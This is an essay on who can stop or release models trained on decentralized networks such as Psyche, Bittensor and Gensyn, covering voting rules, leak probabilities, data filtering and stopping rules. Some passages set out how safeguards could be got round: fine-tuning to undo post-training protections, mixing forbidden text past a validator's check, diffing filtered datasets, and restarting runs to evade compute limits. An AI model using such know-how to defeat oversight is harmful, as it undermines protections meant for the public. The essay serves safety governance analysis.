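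Nous had practical reasons to stop the Consilience run, and it gives no safety reason. Finishing the plan at the same pace would have taken almost 16 times as long as the training already done, and the model still scored no better than chance on MMLU. Nous says its main aim is to produce high-quality models, and Consilience was not on course to be one soon.

### Covenant AI leaves Bittensor

Covenant AI ran three subnets, which are parts of Bittensor each devoted to one kind of work, and trained Covenant-72B on one of them, Templar (subnet 3). On 9 April 2026, Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, announced that the company was leaving Bittensor and accused the network's co-founder, Jacob Steeves, of controlling it while pretending that its governance was shared. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports Dare's claim that Steeves effectively controlled the three-person group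 that approves upgrades and made changes whenever he chose.

Dare accused Steeves of suspending Covenant's emissions (the newly issued tokens that fund a subnet), removing its power to moderate its own chat channels, withdrawing support for its infrastructure, and selling tokens in large, visible amounts during disputes to pressure the company.

Steeves replied the next day, "I do not have the ability to suspend emissions," according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). He said he had sold some of his holdings in Covenant's subnets because they were not running and were destroying nearly all the tokens they should have paid out. The sales changed the emissions, but by his account only in the way anyone's trades would. They came to less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams.

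Steeves also acknowledged that he had temporarily prevented Dare from deleting messages in a channel, because he thought Dare was removing honest criticism. He said he later restored that ability and had never removed Dare's role as moderator. He said he didn't know what the accusation about the infrastructure meant, and he did not address the claim that he controlled the upgrades.

Steeves may be right that he used no special power over the payments, and Covenant may still have lost money because of his token sales. On Bittensor, each subnet has its own token, and trading in that token affects how much the subnet receives. A large holder can therefore reduce a project's funding by selling, even without the power to cut it off directly. But if the subnets really were destroying almost all their payouts, the sales would have made little difference to contributors.

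Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site, reports that a new website, Tao Papers, published internal documents and blockchain records on the day of Dare's announcement. According to Tao Papers, 38 of Bittensor's 41 upgrades between 2023 and 2026 came from infrastructure that Steeves controlled, and the other two signers approved them within minutes without public discussion. If the figures are correct, Steeves usually led the upgrade process and the signatures were a weak check on him. They don't show that he used an upgrade to stop Covenant's payments, and a lead developer might submit most upgrades for ordinary reasons.

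The dispute came after the team had finished Covenant-72B, but it affected what Covenant and the subnet would train next. Bittensor's main token, TAO, fell from $338 to $285 within two hours of the announcement, and later to around $262. A drop that large can also make training unprofitable for participants on other subnets, who had no part in the dispute.

Subnet 3 kept running after its founders left. On 22 April, less than two weeks after their departure, BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) described a plan to train a model there about 14 times the size of Covenant-72B. Steeves had predicted that the subnets would become "headless", or able to run without the team that built them. He also proposed tying ownership of a subnet to tokens that its team locks up for a long time. Investors would see in advance when a team was preparing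 to leave and could support another one. Under this rule, the creator of a run could lose control of the subnet to a rival with more committed backing.

Neither Covenant AI nor Bittensor could stop the other from training. Covenant could take its knowledge and weights to another network, and Bittensor could offer the subnet to someone else. Covenant said it would continue decentralised training outside Bittensor and announce new projects soon. The reports from April describe plans on both sides but no new model.

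### Gensyn pauses RL Swarm

RL Swarm was a reinforcement learning project on Gensyn's public test network, which opened in March 2025. Each participant ran a small model, such as the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, on its own computer. The models answered mathematics, logic or programming problems, criticised one another's answers and revised their own. Each participant used the group's feedback to train its model. Participants could end a round with different weights, unlike in Psyche or Covenant-72B.

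Gensyn's *RL Swarm (Paused)* now says that no official swarms are running but that people can still join community-owned ones. The company's test network overview lists RL Swarm and all Gensyn-hosted nodes as paused. Gensyn almost certainly made the decision itself, since it controlled those nodes and publishes the notice, but it does not say who decided or whether there was a vote.

It also doesn't give a specific reason for the pause. According to the overview, Gensyn is concentrating on Delphi, a prediction market in which AI determines the outcomes, and closed two related products, BlockAssist and CodeAssist, for this reason. RL Swarm probably stopped for the same reason. "Paused" may also be optimistic, because Gensyn's *Welcome* page lists RL Swarm among old products that the company no longer actively maintains.

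Gensyn could stop its own machines and withdraw its support, but it could not stop someone else's swarm or delete the models on participants' computers. The software also let participants upload their models to Hugging Face at the end of a session, and some may have done so.

Neither Nous nor Gensyn gave safety as a reason for its decision, and safety was not among Dare's complaints about Bittensor. The other known interruptions, such as Psyche's automatic return to waiting, are caused by missing computers. Nobody has yet shown that one of these networks would stop because of a worrying test result, especially while its contributors were making money from the training.

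### Continuing from the last checkpoint

Stopping a run prevents a release only if nobody outside the operator's control has a usable copy. This was the case in Pluralis-8B, where contributors had neither end of the model. In a data-parallel run, every participant has the version from the last completed round, which may be newer than the last public checkpoint, and could publish it or train it further.

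Someone continuing the run would need the weights, suitable training text, software and enough computing power. The first three may be easy to get. Psyche's participants also keep private running averages of past corrections to the weights, but a newcomer can build new ones, much as newcomers to Agora do.

Computing power is the main obstacle. Nous designed Consilience to be small enough to train on a single server with eight data-centre processors. Being able to load the model is very different from being able to finish it, however. With 40 billion weights and 18.8 trillion tokens still to go, the rule of thumb for training gives

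$$C \approx 6 \times (4 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.88 \times 10^{13}) \approx 4.5 \times 10^{24}$$

calculations. Eight Nvidia H100 processors working at 40% of their theoretical speed manage about 3.2 × 10¹⁵ a second, so one such server would need roughly 45 years. About 180 of them could do it in three months. That is within reach of a well-funded company but far beyond an individual contributor, and a company with that much hardware would probably prefer to start from a better model.

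If a run stops late, a few participants may have enough computing power to finish it. If Covenant AI had abandoned Covenant-72B at its second public checkpoint, after 420 billion of the eventual 1.1 trillion tokens, one participant with eight B200 processors would have needed a little over two years to process the rest. Five such participants working together would have needed about five months.

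The last 90 rounds, for which the team switched to better data, produced the late jump on MMLU. If the team had instead stopped just before those rounds, that same participant could have processed an equal amount of text in about three weeks. The participant would have needed data of similar quality, but not the validator, the blockchain or anyone's permission.

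## How many contributors could decide on a release together

A contributor with a full copy of the weights can publish them without asking anyone. To decide on a release together, contributors have to agree on who may vote, and then everyone with a copy has to respect the result.

### What gives a contributor a claim to decide

Supplying computing power is the most obvious basis for a claim, because the model couldn't exist without it. Long (2024), in *Protocol Learning, Protocol Models and the Great Convergence*, proposes basing contributors' part-ownership on risk as well as computing. Someone who joins on the first day can't know whether the model will be any good, so an hour of computing then should earn more than an hour at the end. One method is to weight each hour by the model's training loss at the time. If the loss falls from 10 to 2.5, the first hour counts four times as much as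 the last. Long would also let a model's designers train alone at the start, so they earn a stake with their own computing.

Long expects part-owners to care more about the model's quality than people who are paid a flat rate whether or not it works. That is a reason to give them a say in how to build the model. But their income depends on people using it, so they have a financial reason to open it early.

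A network could also give people votes in proportion to the tokens they hold, as many decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) do. DAOs are groups that take decisions through programs on a blockchain. Contributors may earn tokens by working on a run, but they can sell them to people who know nothing about the model. Ownership also tends to be concentrated. According to *Slaying the Dragon* (2025), voters who each hold more than 5% of the vote on a proposal together control 76.2% of the voting power. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 370 proposals at Compound and Uniswap, two cryptocurrency finance projects, where three to five voters could decide most votes.

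People who write the code and prepare the data often know the most about a model's likely faults, which is a good reason to consult them. People who would suffer if someone misused the model also have a claim to be consulted, even if they contributed nothing.

A hypothetical training run shows how much the choice matters. Four companies supply 15 machines each, and 40 individuals supply one each. Founders and investors hold half of the tokens, and contributors split the rest in proportion to the machines they supply. The ten people who worked on the code and data are eight employees of the operator and two of the 40 individuals.

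| Basis for votes | Operator, founders and investors | Four companies | 40 individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per machine | 0% | 60% | 40% |
| One vote per contributor | 0% | 9% | 91% |
| Square root of machines supplied | 0% | 28% | 72% |
| Tokens | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Work on code and data | 80% | 0% | 20% |
| Exposure to the consequences | Almost 0% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |

In the last row, nearly all the votes go to people outside the run, and nobody has a practical way to count them.

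A permissionless network doesn't check who its contributors are, which undermines the rule that looks fairest, one vote per contributor. If the four companies registered every machine under a separate name, there would appear to be 100 contributors, and the companies would again have 60% of the votes. The same trick defeats the square-root rule. A network could let anyone train but require people who want to vote to prove their identity. However, *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026) warns that voter registration can itself concentrate power, as can required deposits and proxy voting.

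Gonka, a network whose members supply computing power for AI, already weights their votes by how much they supply. Gonka's *Proposals* requires at least 33.4% of the total voting power to take part and more than half of the votes, excluding abstentions, to be in favour. Members with 33.4% of the non-abstaining power can veto a proposal that has a majority. Two of the companies and four individuals in the invented run could approve a proposal by themselves if nobody else voted.

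Gonka also activates only a fifth of a member's voting weight automatically. To use the rest, the member must lock up coins as collateral, except during an introductory period of about six months. If the four companies locked up enough coins to use their full weight and the individuals locked up none, the companies' share of the active votes would rise from 60% to 88%.

### The unilateralist's curse

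Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, examine groups in which every member wants what is best for everyone and any member can act alone. Each member estimates, with some error, whether an action would do more good than harm. If the action is harmful, most members will see this and hold back. But it will still happen if one member badly overestimates its value, so the outcome depends on the most optimistic member.

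In 1859, for example, many people could have released rabbits in Australia. Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, thought a few would do little harm and released a dozen or two. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

Bostrom and colleagues express the problem as follows:

$$p = 1-F(-V^*) \qquad\qquad P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

Suppose an action is harmful, with a true value of −1, and people's independent estimates of its value follow a bell curve centered on −1 with a standard deviation of 1. Each person then has a 16% chance of wrongly judging the action worthwhile. In a group of five, the chance that at least one person makes this mistake and acts is 58%, whereas a majority vote would go wrong only about 3% of the time.

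The second formula also applies to leaks. Here p is the chance that a given holder publishes the weights against the group's wishes, whether from misjudgement, for money or out of spite. If p is 1%, the chance that at least one person publishes is about 10% for 10 holders and 50% for the 70 known participants in Covenant-72B. It is 96% for 330 holders, which matches the number of contributor machines in Pluralis-8B.

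If the network splits the model into S stages with m holders each, publishing it takes at least one willing holder on every stage:

$$P_{\text{split}} = \left(1-(1-p)^m\right)^S = \left(1-0.99^{47}\right)^7 \approx 0.1\%$$

This applies to the same 330 holders, with about 47 on each of seven stages. In Pluralis-8B itself, contributors could not have published a complete model, because Pluralis kept the first and last stages on its own machines.

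Both calculations treat each machine as a separate decision-maker, but the 330 machines belonged to 176 operators. With 176 decision-makers, the chance of a leak falls to 83% if each holds the whole model and to about 0.003% if each holds one stage.

The formula also assumes that holders decide independently. A sharp fall in the token price might tempt many of them to leak at the same time, and one leak might persuade others that secrecy no longer matters. If all holders made the same choice, the chance of publication would be 1% in both designs. Shared motives therefore make a leak less likely than the formula predicts when everyone has the whole model, and more likely when the model is split.

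The 0.1% figure for the split model also assumes that each holder keeps the same stage. A machine that leaves and returns may get a different stage and keep its copy of the first. If each of the 330 holders had collected two different stages, the chance that willing holders could put together a full set would rise to about 7%. The copies would also have to work together, and Long and colleagues propose constantly changing the weights to prevent this.

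In a data-parallel network, turnover increases n because people who leave keep their copies of the weights. n therefore includes everyone who has ever taken part, although the oldest copies are the least useful. Those who have left may have no vote. In Gonka's *voting on proposals*, a member that fails the network's check on its computing work loses its voting weight. If a training network used this rule, many people could hold the weights but have no say in the release decision they were supposed to respect.

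### Remedies and objections

Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which people who could act alone become more reluctant to do so, by enough to cancel out the bias. They suggest several ways to apply it.

Members can share their information and reasoning before deciding. This may be impossible if they can't identify one another, as in a network of anonymous contributors. It can also be dangerous, because someone who has found that a model gives good advice on making a weapon might have to explain the discovery to strangers to persuade them.

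People can also correct for the curse without talking to anyone. A person who favours acting should consider that their opinion decides the matter only if everyone else was more pessimistic. In one version of the model, each of two people should act only if they estimate the value of acting at more than 0.54 standard deviations of the estimation error, and each of four people only if they estimate it at more than 1. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that many people could do this calculation in practice. A contributor would also need to know roughly how many others hold the weights.

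People can instead keep their own opinions but defer to the group when they act. They might follow an existing law or custom, hold a majority vote, or act only if they believe a majority would agree. In 1974, American microbiologists paused research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety, and the pause held until they agreed on guidelines at the Asilomar conference in February 1975. An anonymous contributor has less to lose by ignoring an agreement than those scientists, who had careers and reputations to protect.

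Deciding who should vote is also hard. Limiting a vote to people able to act leaves out those who thought the action was a bad idea and so never acquired the means. In a training network, people who oppose publishing weights are unlikely to supply computers, so a vote among contributors will probably lean towards release. Bostrom and colleagues also consider excluding anyone who would ignore the result. That may be fair, but the people excluded would still have the weights and could release them.

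The main objection is historical. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, and most people with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues admit that defying the majority may have done more good than harm overall, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this admission to argue against their principle. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that Ellsberg might have won a vote that included the public.

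Ellsberg's example supports leaking information about a model more than leaking its weights. A contributor who learned that an operator was hiding an alarming test result could publish the result and keep the weights private.

Giving everyone a veto creates the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic person then decides. If each of 70 contributors had a 1% chance of objecting by mistake, they would block about half of all worthwhile releases.

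### How BigScience released BLOOM

BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion weights, is an example of a large group shaping a release. BigScience, a collaboration coordinated by Hugging Face, trained it on a French public supercomputer. More than 1,200 people registered, and *BigScience* (Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues, 2022) reports traceable contributions from 365 of them. Participants formed 30 working groups and tried to decide by consensus. Before going ahead, a group was supposed to address every concern raised by people who were affected by the decision or knew the subject.

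The participants also wrote an ethical charter. They debated its values, such as inclusivity, in regular calls and written comments, but few joined in until there was a first draft. They adopted the final version through a questionnaire, which left less room for nuance but reached people who had no time for the debate.

A charter is hard to enforce by itself, as *Stronger Together* (Pistilli, Jernite and colleagues, 2023) points out, so BigScience turned its values into licence terms. The participants first considered banning commercial use. But they couldn't define it clearly, and whether a use made money often had little to do with whether it was harmful, according to *Social Context of LLMs* (Jernite, Talat and colleagues, 2022). They instead forbade particular harmful uses, and anyone who shares BLOOM or a model derived from it has to pass on at least the same restrictions.

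BigScience planned to make the weights widely available after training. Before that, participants proposed tests of the model's abilities and biases, to be used during and after the last phase of training, and held a hackathon to put the tests into a common format. They also drafted a model card, a document describing the model's intended uses and limits, and drew on it when choosing which uses to prohibit. BigScience released the model in early July 2022.

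After publishing the licence, the organisers asked for comments in *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, an online discussion opened by BigScience member yjernite. One researcher objected to the requirement to disclose that text is machine-generated. He worked on evading censorship by hiding messages in ordinary-looking text, which fails if the text is labelled. BigScience promised to discuss the point, but people could already download the model under the existing terms.

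Participants helped decide how to release BLOOM, but the decision to release it was made before most of them joined. *BLOOM* (2022), the paper on the model, describes public release as the goal of the collaboration. Hugging Face's chief scientific officer had final authority over decisions, and only the company's staff dealt with the supercomputer's administrators, according to Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025) in *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*. When consensus took too long, Hugging Face assigned people to meet the deadline, and Akiki and colleagues doubt that the project would have achieved as much without them.

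BigScience could discuss the release for months because its volunteers didn't need the weights to take part. They contributed mostly knowledge and labour, while the training ran on a single supercomputer. In a data-parallel network, every contributor would have had a copy of the weights long before the group agreed on a licence.

### Who decides in other open projects

Linåker and colleagues interviewed 17 developers from 14 open language-model projects, including BLOOM. A single company or research institute ran some of them, several institutions jointly ran others, and the rest were volunteer projects backed by a company or non-profit. Even in the volunteer projects, a small group usually made the main decisions. The SpeakLeash Foundation's Polish community has about 100 active members and more than 3,500 passive ones on Discord, but its founders make the critical decisions about training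 its Bielik models. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, invites suggestions for its widely used software and leaves the final choice to its core team.

In the German project OpenGPT-X, ten organisations divided the work under a grant agreement. This is closer to a whitelisted run than a permissionless one, because the partners know one another and have signed terms.

Some projects decide whether to release a model based on who funded it. A developer at the National Library of Norway told Linåker and colleagues that the library releases whatever it is allowed to because the government funds it. On this view, taxpayers have the strongest claim, although nobody consults them about each model.

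An EleutherAI developer thought, according to an interview, that governing BigScience by committee had taken a lot of work and time. The developer called committees a very inefficient way to reach consensus, and said that a decision meant to guide dozens of people is about finding a compromise rather than agreement. In a closing survey, which only 24 people answered, most of the BigScience participants' suggestions for improvement were for a bit more steering, more funding or the chance to join earlier.

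### No known vote on releasing a model

No training network is known to have held a vote of its token holders or contributors on whether to release a model. None of the main networks has announced such a vote or published a result, though contributors may have discussed releases in private channels.

Gonka comes closest to letting contributors decide on a release together, because its members can vote on "introducing new models". Its rules don't mention releasing weights that the network has trained. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a 2026 survey, reports that Bittensor uses token-weighted votes to govern its subnets and distribute rewards. The fairness of that process was at issue when Covenant AI left. The survey finds that governance in decentralised AI projects still covers only technical settings, not the models themselves.

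In a press release that DL News carried, the AI company Sentient promised participants in a campaign part-ownership of its model Dobby through digital certificates. The announcement does not offer owners a vote on whether to release the model. The certificates include "fingerprints", hidden keys that help holders check whether someone is using the model legitimately, which might help them notice misuse after a release.

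### Whether a decision can bind people who already have the weights

In a data-parallel network, no voting rule can stop a person with a full copy from publishing it. The rules differ in how many people can want a release and be refused one. In the next table, the 44 contributors from the invented run have one vote each, everyone votes, and a tie counts as a refusal. The committee has five contributors. The last column is based on an assumed 10% chance that each contributor who wanted a release and was refused publishes anyway.

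| Rule | Fewest people who can approve | Fewest people who can refuse | Most contributors a refusal can disappoint | Chance that at least one of them publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 23 | 22 | 22 | 90% |
| Veto for everyone | 44 | 1 | 43 | 99% |
| Committee of five | 3 | 3 | 41 | 99% |
| Operator's choice | The operator | The operator | 44 | 99% |

These are worst cases, and a refusal that nearly everyone supports would be much safer. Majority voting has a slight advantage because it never disappoints more than half of the contributors. People may also accept a result more readily if they had a vote, though no training network has tested this with a release.

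Punishing a leak would also be difficult. Covenant-72B's participants all had identical copies of the weights, so a leaked file would not show who had published it.

A vote to publish is final, but after a vote to withhold, any member can publish the weights the next day. A vote to withhold still has some effect, because the group can keep the model off its official page, decline to run a hosted service, keep a privately trained chat version to itself and stop paying for further training.

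Splitting a model among contributors makes a release easier to block, but not by as much as the number of contributors suggests. If 330 holders are spread evenly over seven stages, seven willing people (2% of the holders), one from each stage, could publish the model even if everyone else refused. A release is certain to be blocked only if all 47 or so holders of at least one stage refuse, so where the dissenters are in the network matters more than how many there are.

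In Pluralis-8B, the contributors could not have released the model without Pluralis because they lacked its two end stages. Pluralis could have published it even if all 176 operators had objected.

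## Which decisions can be made before a run begins

An operator cannot hold back the weights of a permissionless data-parallel run once the run has started, so it has to settle some questions before launch that a private laboratory can leave until it has a finished model to examine.

### Launching a run as a release decision

If strangers will receive every version of a model and nobody can take the copies back, starting the run seems to amount to releasing whatever it produces. On this view, anyone with a reason to withhold the finished model should raise it before the first round.

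Launching a permissionless run starts the release of its weights but doesn't settle how far the release will go. The initial weights are random numbers, and releasing them harms nobody. Each later version exists only because the run continued, so every round releases another version unless someone stops the run first. Nous Research stopped Consilience after training on 6% of the planned text, so the launch led to the release of far less than the plan implied. The launch still deserves most of the scrutiny, because the run continues without any further decision, while stopping it requires someone to notice a problem and act on it while contributors are earning money.

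Operators also change their plans during a run. Midway through Covenant-72B, Lidin and colleagues had too few participants to reach their target amount of text on schedule, so they lengthened the run and spent 13,500 steps at a constant learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Near the end they switched to different data. A change of data therefore needs its own decision unless the plan approved at launch already names the new data.

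The argument also fails for anything the operator adds privately afterwards. Launching Covenant-72B committed the team to sharing the base model but did not commit them to sharing the chat version.

Deciding at launch is difficult mainly because there is no model to test. An operator could privately train a small model on the same data and test that. Nous Research already plans small experiments on Psyche to compare mixtures of training data, and it could also check the resulting models for dangerous knowledge. By the rule of thumb used for the larger runs, a pilot with 7 billion weights and 140 billion tokens would take about 6 × 10²¹ calculations, or just over 1% of what Covenant-72B used. A bad result would be a strong reason to change the data, but a good result would be only moderately reassuring, because a small model may lack abilities that a larger one develops from the same text.

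### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A model that has never read about a subject is harder to turn into an expert on it than one that has only learned to refuse questions about it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary web text and others on text with material related to biological threats removed.

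Their filter had two stages. They first used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on the subject, then searched the training text for those terms. About 92% of documents contained too few of them to need further review. The rest went to a small classifier trained on expert-labelled examples. The classifier used 0.83% as much computing as training the model, and all the filtering took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 processors. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document flagged by the term search, which was 8.4% of the main training text.

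O'Brien and colleagues measured knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on topics such as virology that bear on biological weapons without being dangerous themselves. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, against 25% for guessing, so a model can do well without knowing the subject. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a test in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. On that harder test, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

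To imitate an attacker, the researchers then fine-tuned the models on the scientific documents for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as long as the best of those safeguards. One post-training safeguard, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. Even harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid it, but the same fine-tuning taught the filtered models nothing about biological threats.

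This kind of protection suits a training network because it stays in the weights wherever they go. The computing needed for filtering depends on the amount of text, not the size of the model, so the same filter would have used only about 0.08% of the computing in the Covenant-72B run. O'Brien and colleagues used a version of DCLM, the web collection that supplied nearly all of Covenant's text. Lidin and colleagues prepared the text centrally and put it in online storage for participants to download. They could have filtered it at that stage, but they describe no filter for dangerous subjects.

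The protection has limits, and some are worse in a network. In the experiment, the attack took 17 hours on two processors. A Covenant participant with eight newer processors could process 305 million tokens in about nine hours, even with a model ten times the size, and could easily continue for a month. O'Brien and colleagues expect the shortage of good data to hinder attackers more than the cost of computing, since the WMDP questions and documents cost over $200,000 to produce. But if a network says which public collection it filtered and gives contributors the filtered text, anyone can compare the two to recover what was removed. O'Brien and colleagues avoided publishing the text they had removed. A network could hide some of the harmful text by also removing a large amount of harmless text at random.

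Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that a user supplies. When the researchers gave a filtered model the relevant scientific abstract, it answered questions about the abstract well. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. All of this evidence comes from fairly weak models answering multiple-choice questions, which is very different from helping someone in a laboratory.

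Results elsewhere are mixed. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, conclude that filtering works best on whole fields of science or engineering. It works less well on narrow scientific topics and on tendencies, such as using toxic language, that don't depend on precise facts. They also report that one attempt at filtering had little effect on OpenAI's gpt-oss. A developer may discover such a failure only at the end of a long run and have to train the model again. A private developer can discard the first model, but a network's contributors would already have it, which is the best reason to try a filter on a small private model before launch.

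### Moonshot's filter for hacking

Hacking is harder to filter, because a model that can find and repair faults in software has learned most of what it needs to exploit them. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro provides a rare measurement of how much filtering can achieve. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), a summary of the company's announcement, reports that Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws as post-training grew. The company traced the improvement to security-related text in the data used between pre-training and post-training, and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the general programming tasks.

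Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. The model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to make the program run code the model had chosen. The released version scored 81%, against 90.5% for the version trained without the cuts and 33.3% for Kimi K3.

Filtering therefore removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3, but it doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. It may also have affected how much the release added to what open models could already do. Constantin reports that, by Moonshot's count, a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7%, which is above the filtered Kimi and below the unfiltered one. On this test, Moonshot met its stated aim of not setting a new record for open models.

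Several differences could explain the contrast with *Deep Ignorance*. Hacking overlaps with ordinary programming more than weapons biology overlaps with the rest of science. Moonshot AI also filtered late, when it trained K3 further to make K3.1 Pro, and K3 may already have learned much about hacking. Finally, one team measured recall of facts, while the other measured success at a practical task. The coverage of Moonshot's experiment mentions no attempt to restore the hacking ability by fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether fine-tuning could recover the lost 9.5 points.

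### Checking what contributors train on

An operator can filter the text it hands out, but contributors do the training on their own machines and could use something else. Gauntlet, the scoring system behind Covenant-72B, includes a partial check. It gives each participant its own portion of the data in every round. The validator then measures how much the participant's update Δ reduces the model's prediction error L on a sample of text D:

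$$\text{LossScore}(\Delta, D) = L(\theta, D) - L(\theta-\beta\Delta, D)$$

Here θ is the current weights, and β is a small number that scales the update down for the test. The validator calculates this score twice, once on text from the participant's own portion and once on random text from elsewhere in the data. A model improves most on the text it has just practised on, so an honest participant should usually score higher on its own portion. The validator keeps a running record μ of these comparisons:

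$$\mu_{\text{new}} = \gamma\,\mu_{\text{old}} + (1-\gamma)\,\text{sign}\big(\text{LossScore}(\Delta, D_{\text{own}}) - \text{LossScore}(\Delta, D_{\text{random}})\big)$$

The sign is +1 if the participant did better on its own portion and −1 if it did worse, and γ sets how slowly old results fade. If an honest participant wins the comparison 80% of the time, μ settles around 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A participant that ignored its assigned text would win about half the time, so its μ would settle around zero. The validator multiplies μ by the participant's other rating to get its score, so a participant with a μ near zero gets a score near zero.

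Lidin and colleagues designed this check to catch people who copy someone else's update or submit one update under two names. It shows whether a participant used the assigned text, but not whether they also used other text. Lidin and colleagues welcome extra work, and in a simulation, a participant that trained on twice the usual amount of text earned a clearly better rating. A participant could therefore mix forbidden text with the assigned text and still pass.

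If a Covenant-72B participant with spare hardware had added one token of such text for every ten assigned, they would have trained on 305 million tokens of it, the amount in the *Deep Ignorance* attack, in about 260 rounds, or less than four days. The effect on the shared model would have been much weaker than in that attack, because the network averages each update with about 16 others. Several participants doing this would have had more influence.

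A validator could check directly for training on a forbidden subject by keeping a private set of texts on that subject and rejecting updates that make the model noticeably better at predicting them. Single updates give noisy results, so the validator would have to track each participant over many rounds. Lidin and colleagues describe no such test.

A more basic limit is that a contributor who wants a dangerous model doesn't need to corrupt the shared one. They can fine-tune their own copy privately, where no validator sees the data. Checking contributors' data protects the people who will use the official model, but the only protection against a contributor's private copy is that a model trained on filtered data is slower to learn the subject that was removed.

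### Limits on size and computing

An operator can also promise in advance to keep a model below a certain size and amount of training. The number of weights is easy to commit to, because every participant can see it and changing it midway would mean redesigning the model. The amount of training is harder to commit to. Kryś and colleagues explain that regulators use the amount of computing as a rough measure of a model's abilities, and an operator can use the same reasoning to estimate before launch how its model will compare with those already public.

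For Covenant-72B, an outsider could have made the estimate from the rules of the run. At most 20 updates counted in each round, and each came from about 11.8 million tokens of text. Over 6,190 rounds, the most the model could have learned from is

$$D_{\max} = 20 \times 11.8\text{ million} \times 6{,}190 \approx 1.46\text{ trillion tokens}$$

With 72.7 billion weights, that gives a ceiling of about 6.4 × 10²³ calculations. LLaMA-2-70B, which anyone could download from 2023, took about 8.4 × 10²³ by the same rule. The operator could have concluded before the first round that the finished model would probably be no more capable than one already available. Covenant-72B did turn out to be about as capable as LLaMA-2-70B, scoring slightly better on some tests and slightly worse on others.

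A blockchain contract or validator can also easily apply a limit on rounds and on updates per round. But this limits total computation only if participants process the standard amount of text, and Gauntlet rewards those who process more. For the earlier 1.2-billion-parameter run, Lidin and colleagues could say only that the model was trained on between 100 and 200 billion tokens.

An operator could also get around its own limit by ending a run at the ceiling and starting a "new" one from the last checkpoint, so a useful limit would have to count the computing that went into the starting weights. Kryś and colleagues describe how a developer could similarly evade regulators by splitting one training run among several cloud companies so that each sees only a small job. A limit on total computing would also have missed the late jump in Covenant-72B's MMLU score, which took very little extra training.

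Limits work best for ruling out concern. An operator has a good argument for going ahead if the planned run is well below already public models in size, computing and data quality. The limit is a poor guide to whether a run above that level will produce a dangerous model.

### Stopping rules written in advance

A stopping rule states, before launch, which test results will end the run and who will act on them. Its advantage is that people agree to it before they have months of work and unpaid tokens at stake. It needs a test, a schedule of checkpoints, a threshold, a named body and a deadline for each step.

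The threshold has to be lower than the ability the operator wants to avoid, because the model goes on improving while everyone waits for the verdict. In the worst case, a checkpoint scores just under the threshold and passes. The next test begins i days later, and another d days go by before its result stops the run. If the score rises by g points a day and M is the highest acceptable score, the threshold T should be no higher than

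$$T = M - g\,(i+d)$$

In an invented example, the operator of a run never wants contributors to have a model that solves more than 50% of the tasks on a hacking test. The operator tests a checkpoint every 7 days. The testers need 10 days, the named body has 3 days to decide, and the operator has one day to halt training, for a delay of 14 days. Adding the 7 days between checkpoints, the model could train for up to 21 days after reaching the threshold. If the score rises by one point a week, the threshold is therefore 50 − 3 = 47%. The next table shows how other choices change it.

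| Rule | Threshold if the score rises 1 point a week | Threshold if it rises 5 points a week |
|---|---|---|
| Test every 7 days, 14-day delay | 47% | 35% |
| Test every 7 days, 3-day delay | 49% | 43% |
| Test every 7 days, with training paused until the verdict | 49% | 45% |
| Test every 28 days, 14-day delay | 44% | 20% |

Frequent tests and quick decisions let a run go further before it has to stop, but they cost more. In the first row, each test takes longer than the gap between checkpoints, so the operator would need two teams of testers.

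The rate of improvement is the weakest part of the calculation. Between its second public checkpoint and its final change of data, Covenant-72B gained about two points a week on MMLU, assuming the run never paused. Its score then jumped late in the run, too fast for any weekly test to catch. A sensible rule would therefore require either a pause before any change of data or for the operator to try the new data privately first.

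Tests are also imprecise. With 100 tasks and a true success rate of 40%, the measured score will often be off by about 5 points by chance, so a cautious operator would lower the threshold by another 5 or 10 points and would sometimes stop a harmless run as a result.

A more serious weakness is that a stopping rule that tests checkpoints as they are would miss what a model could do after more post-training. Kimi K3 would have stayed below the table's 35% threshold on Moonshot's test, but more post-training turned the same model into the far stronger K3.1 Pro. The testers would have to fine-tune each checkpoint as an attacker might, or set the threshold low enough to allow for other people's post-training. A threshold that low could stop almost any useful run.

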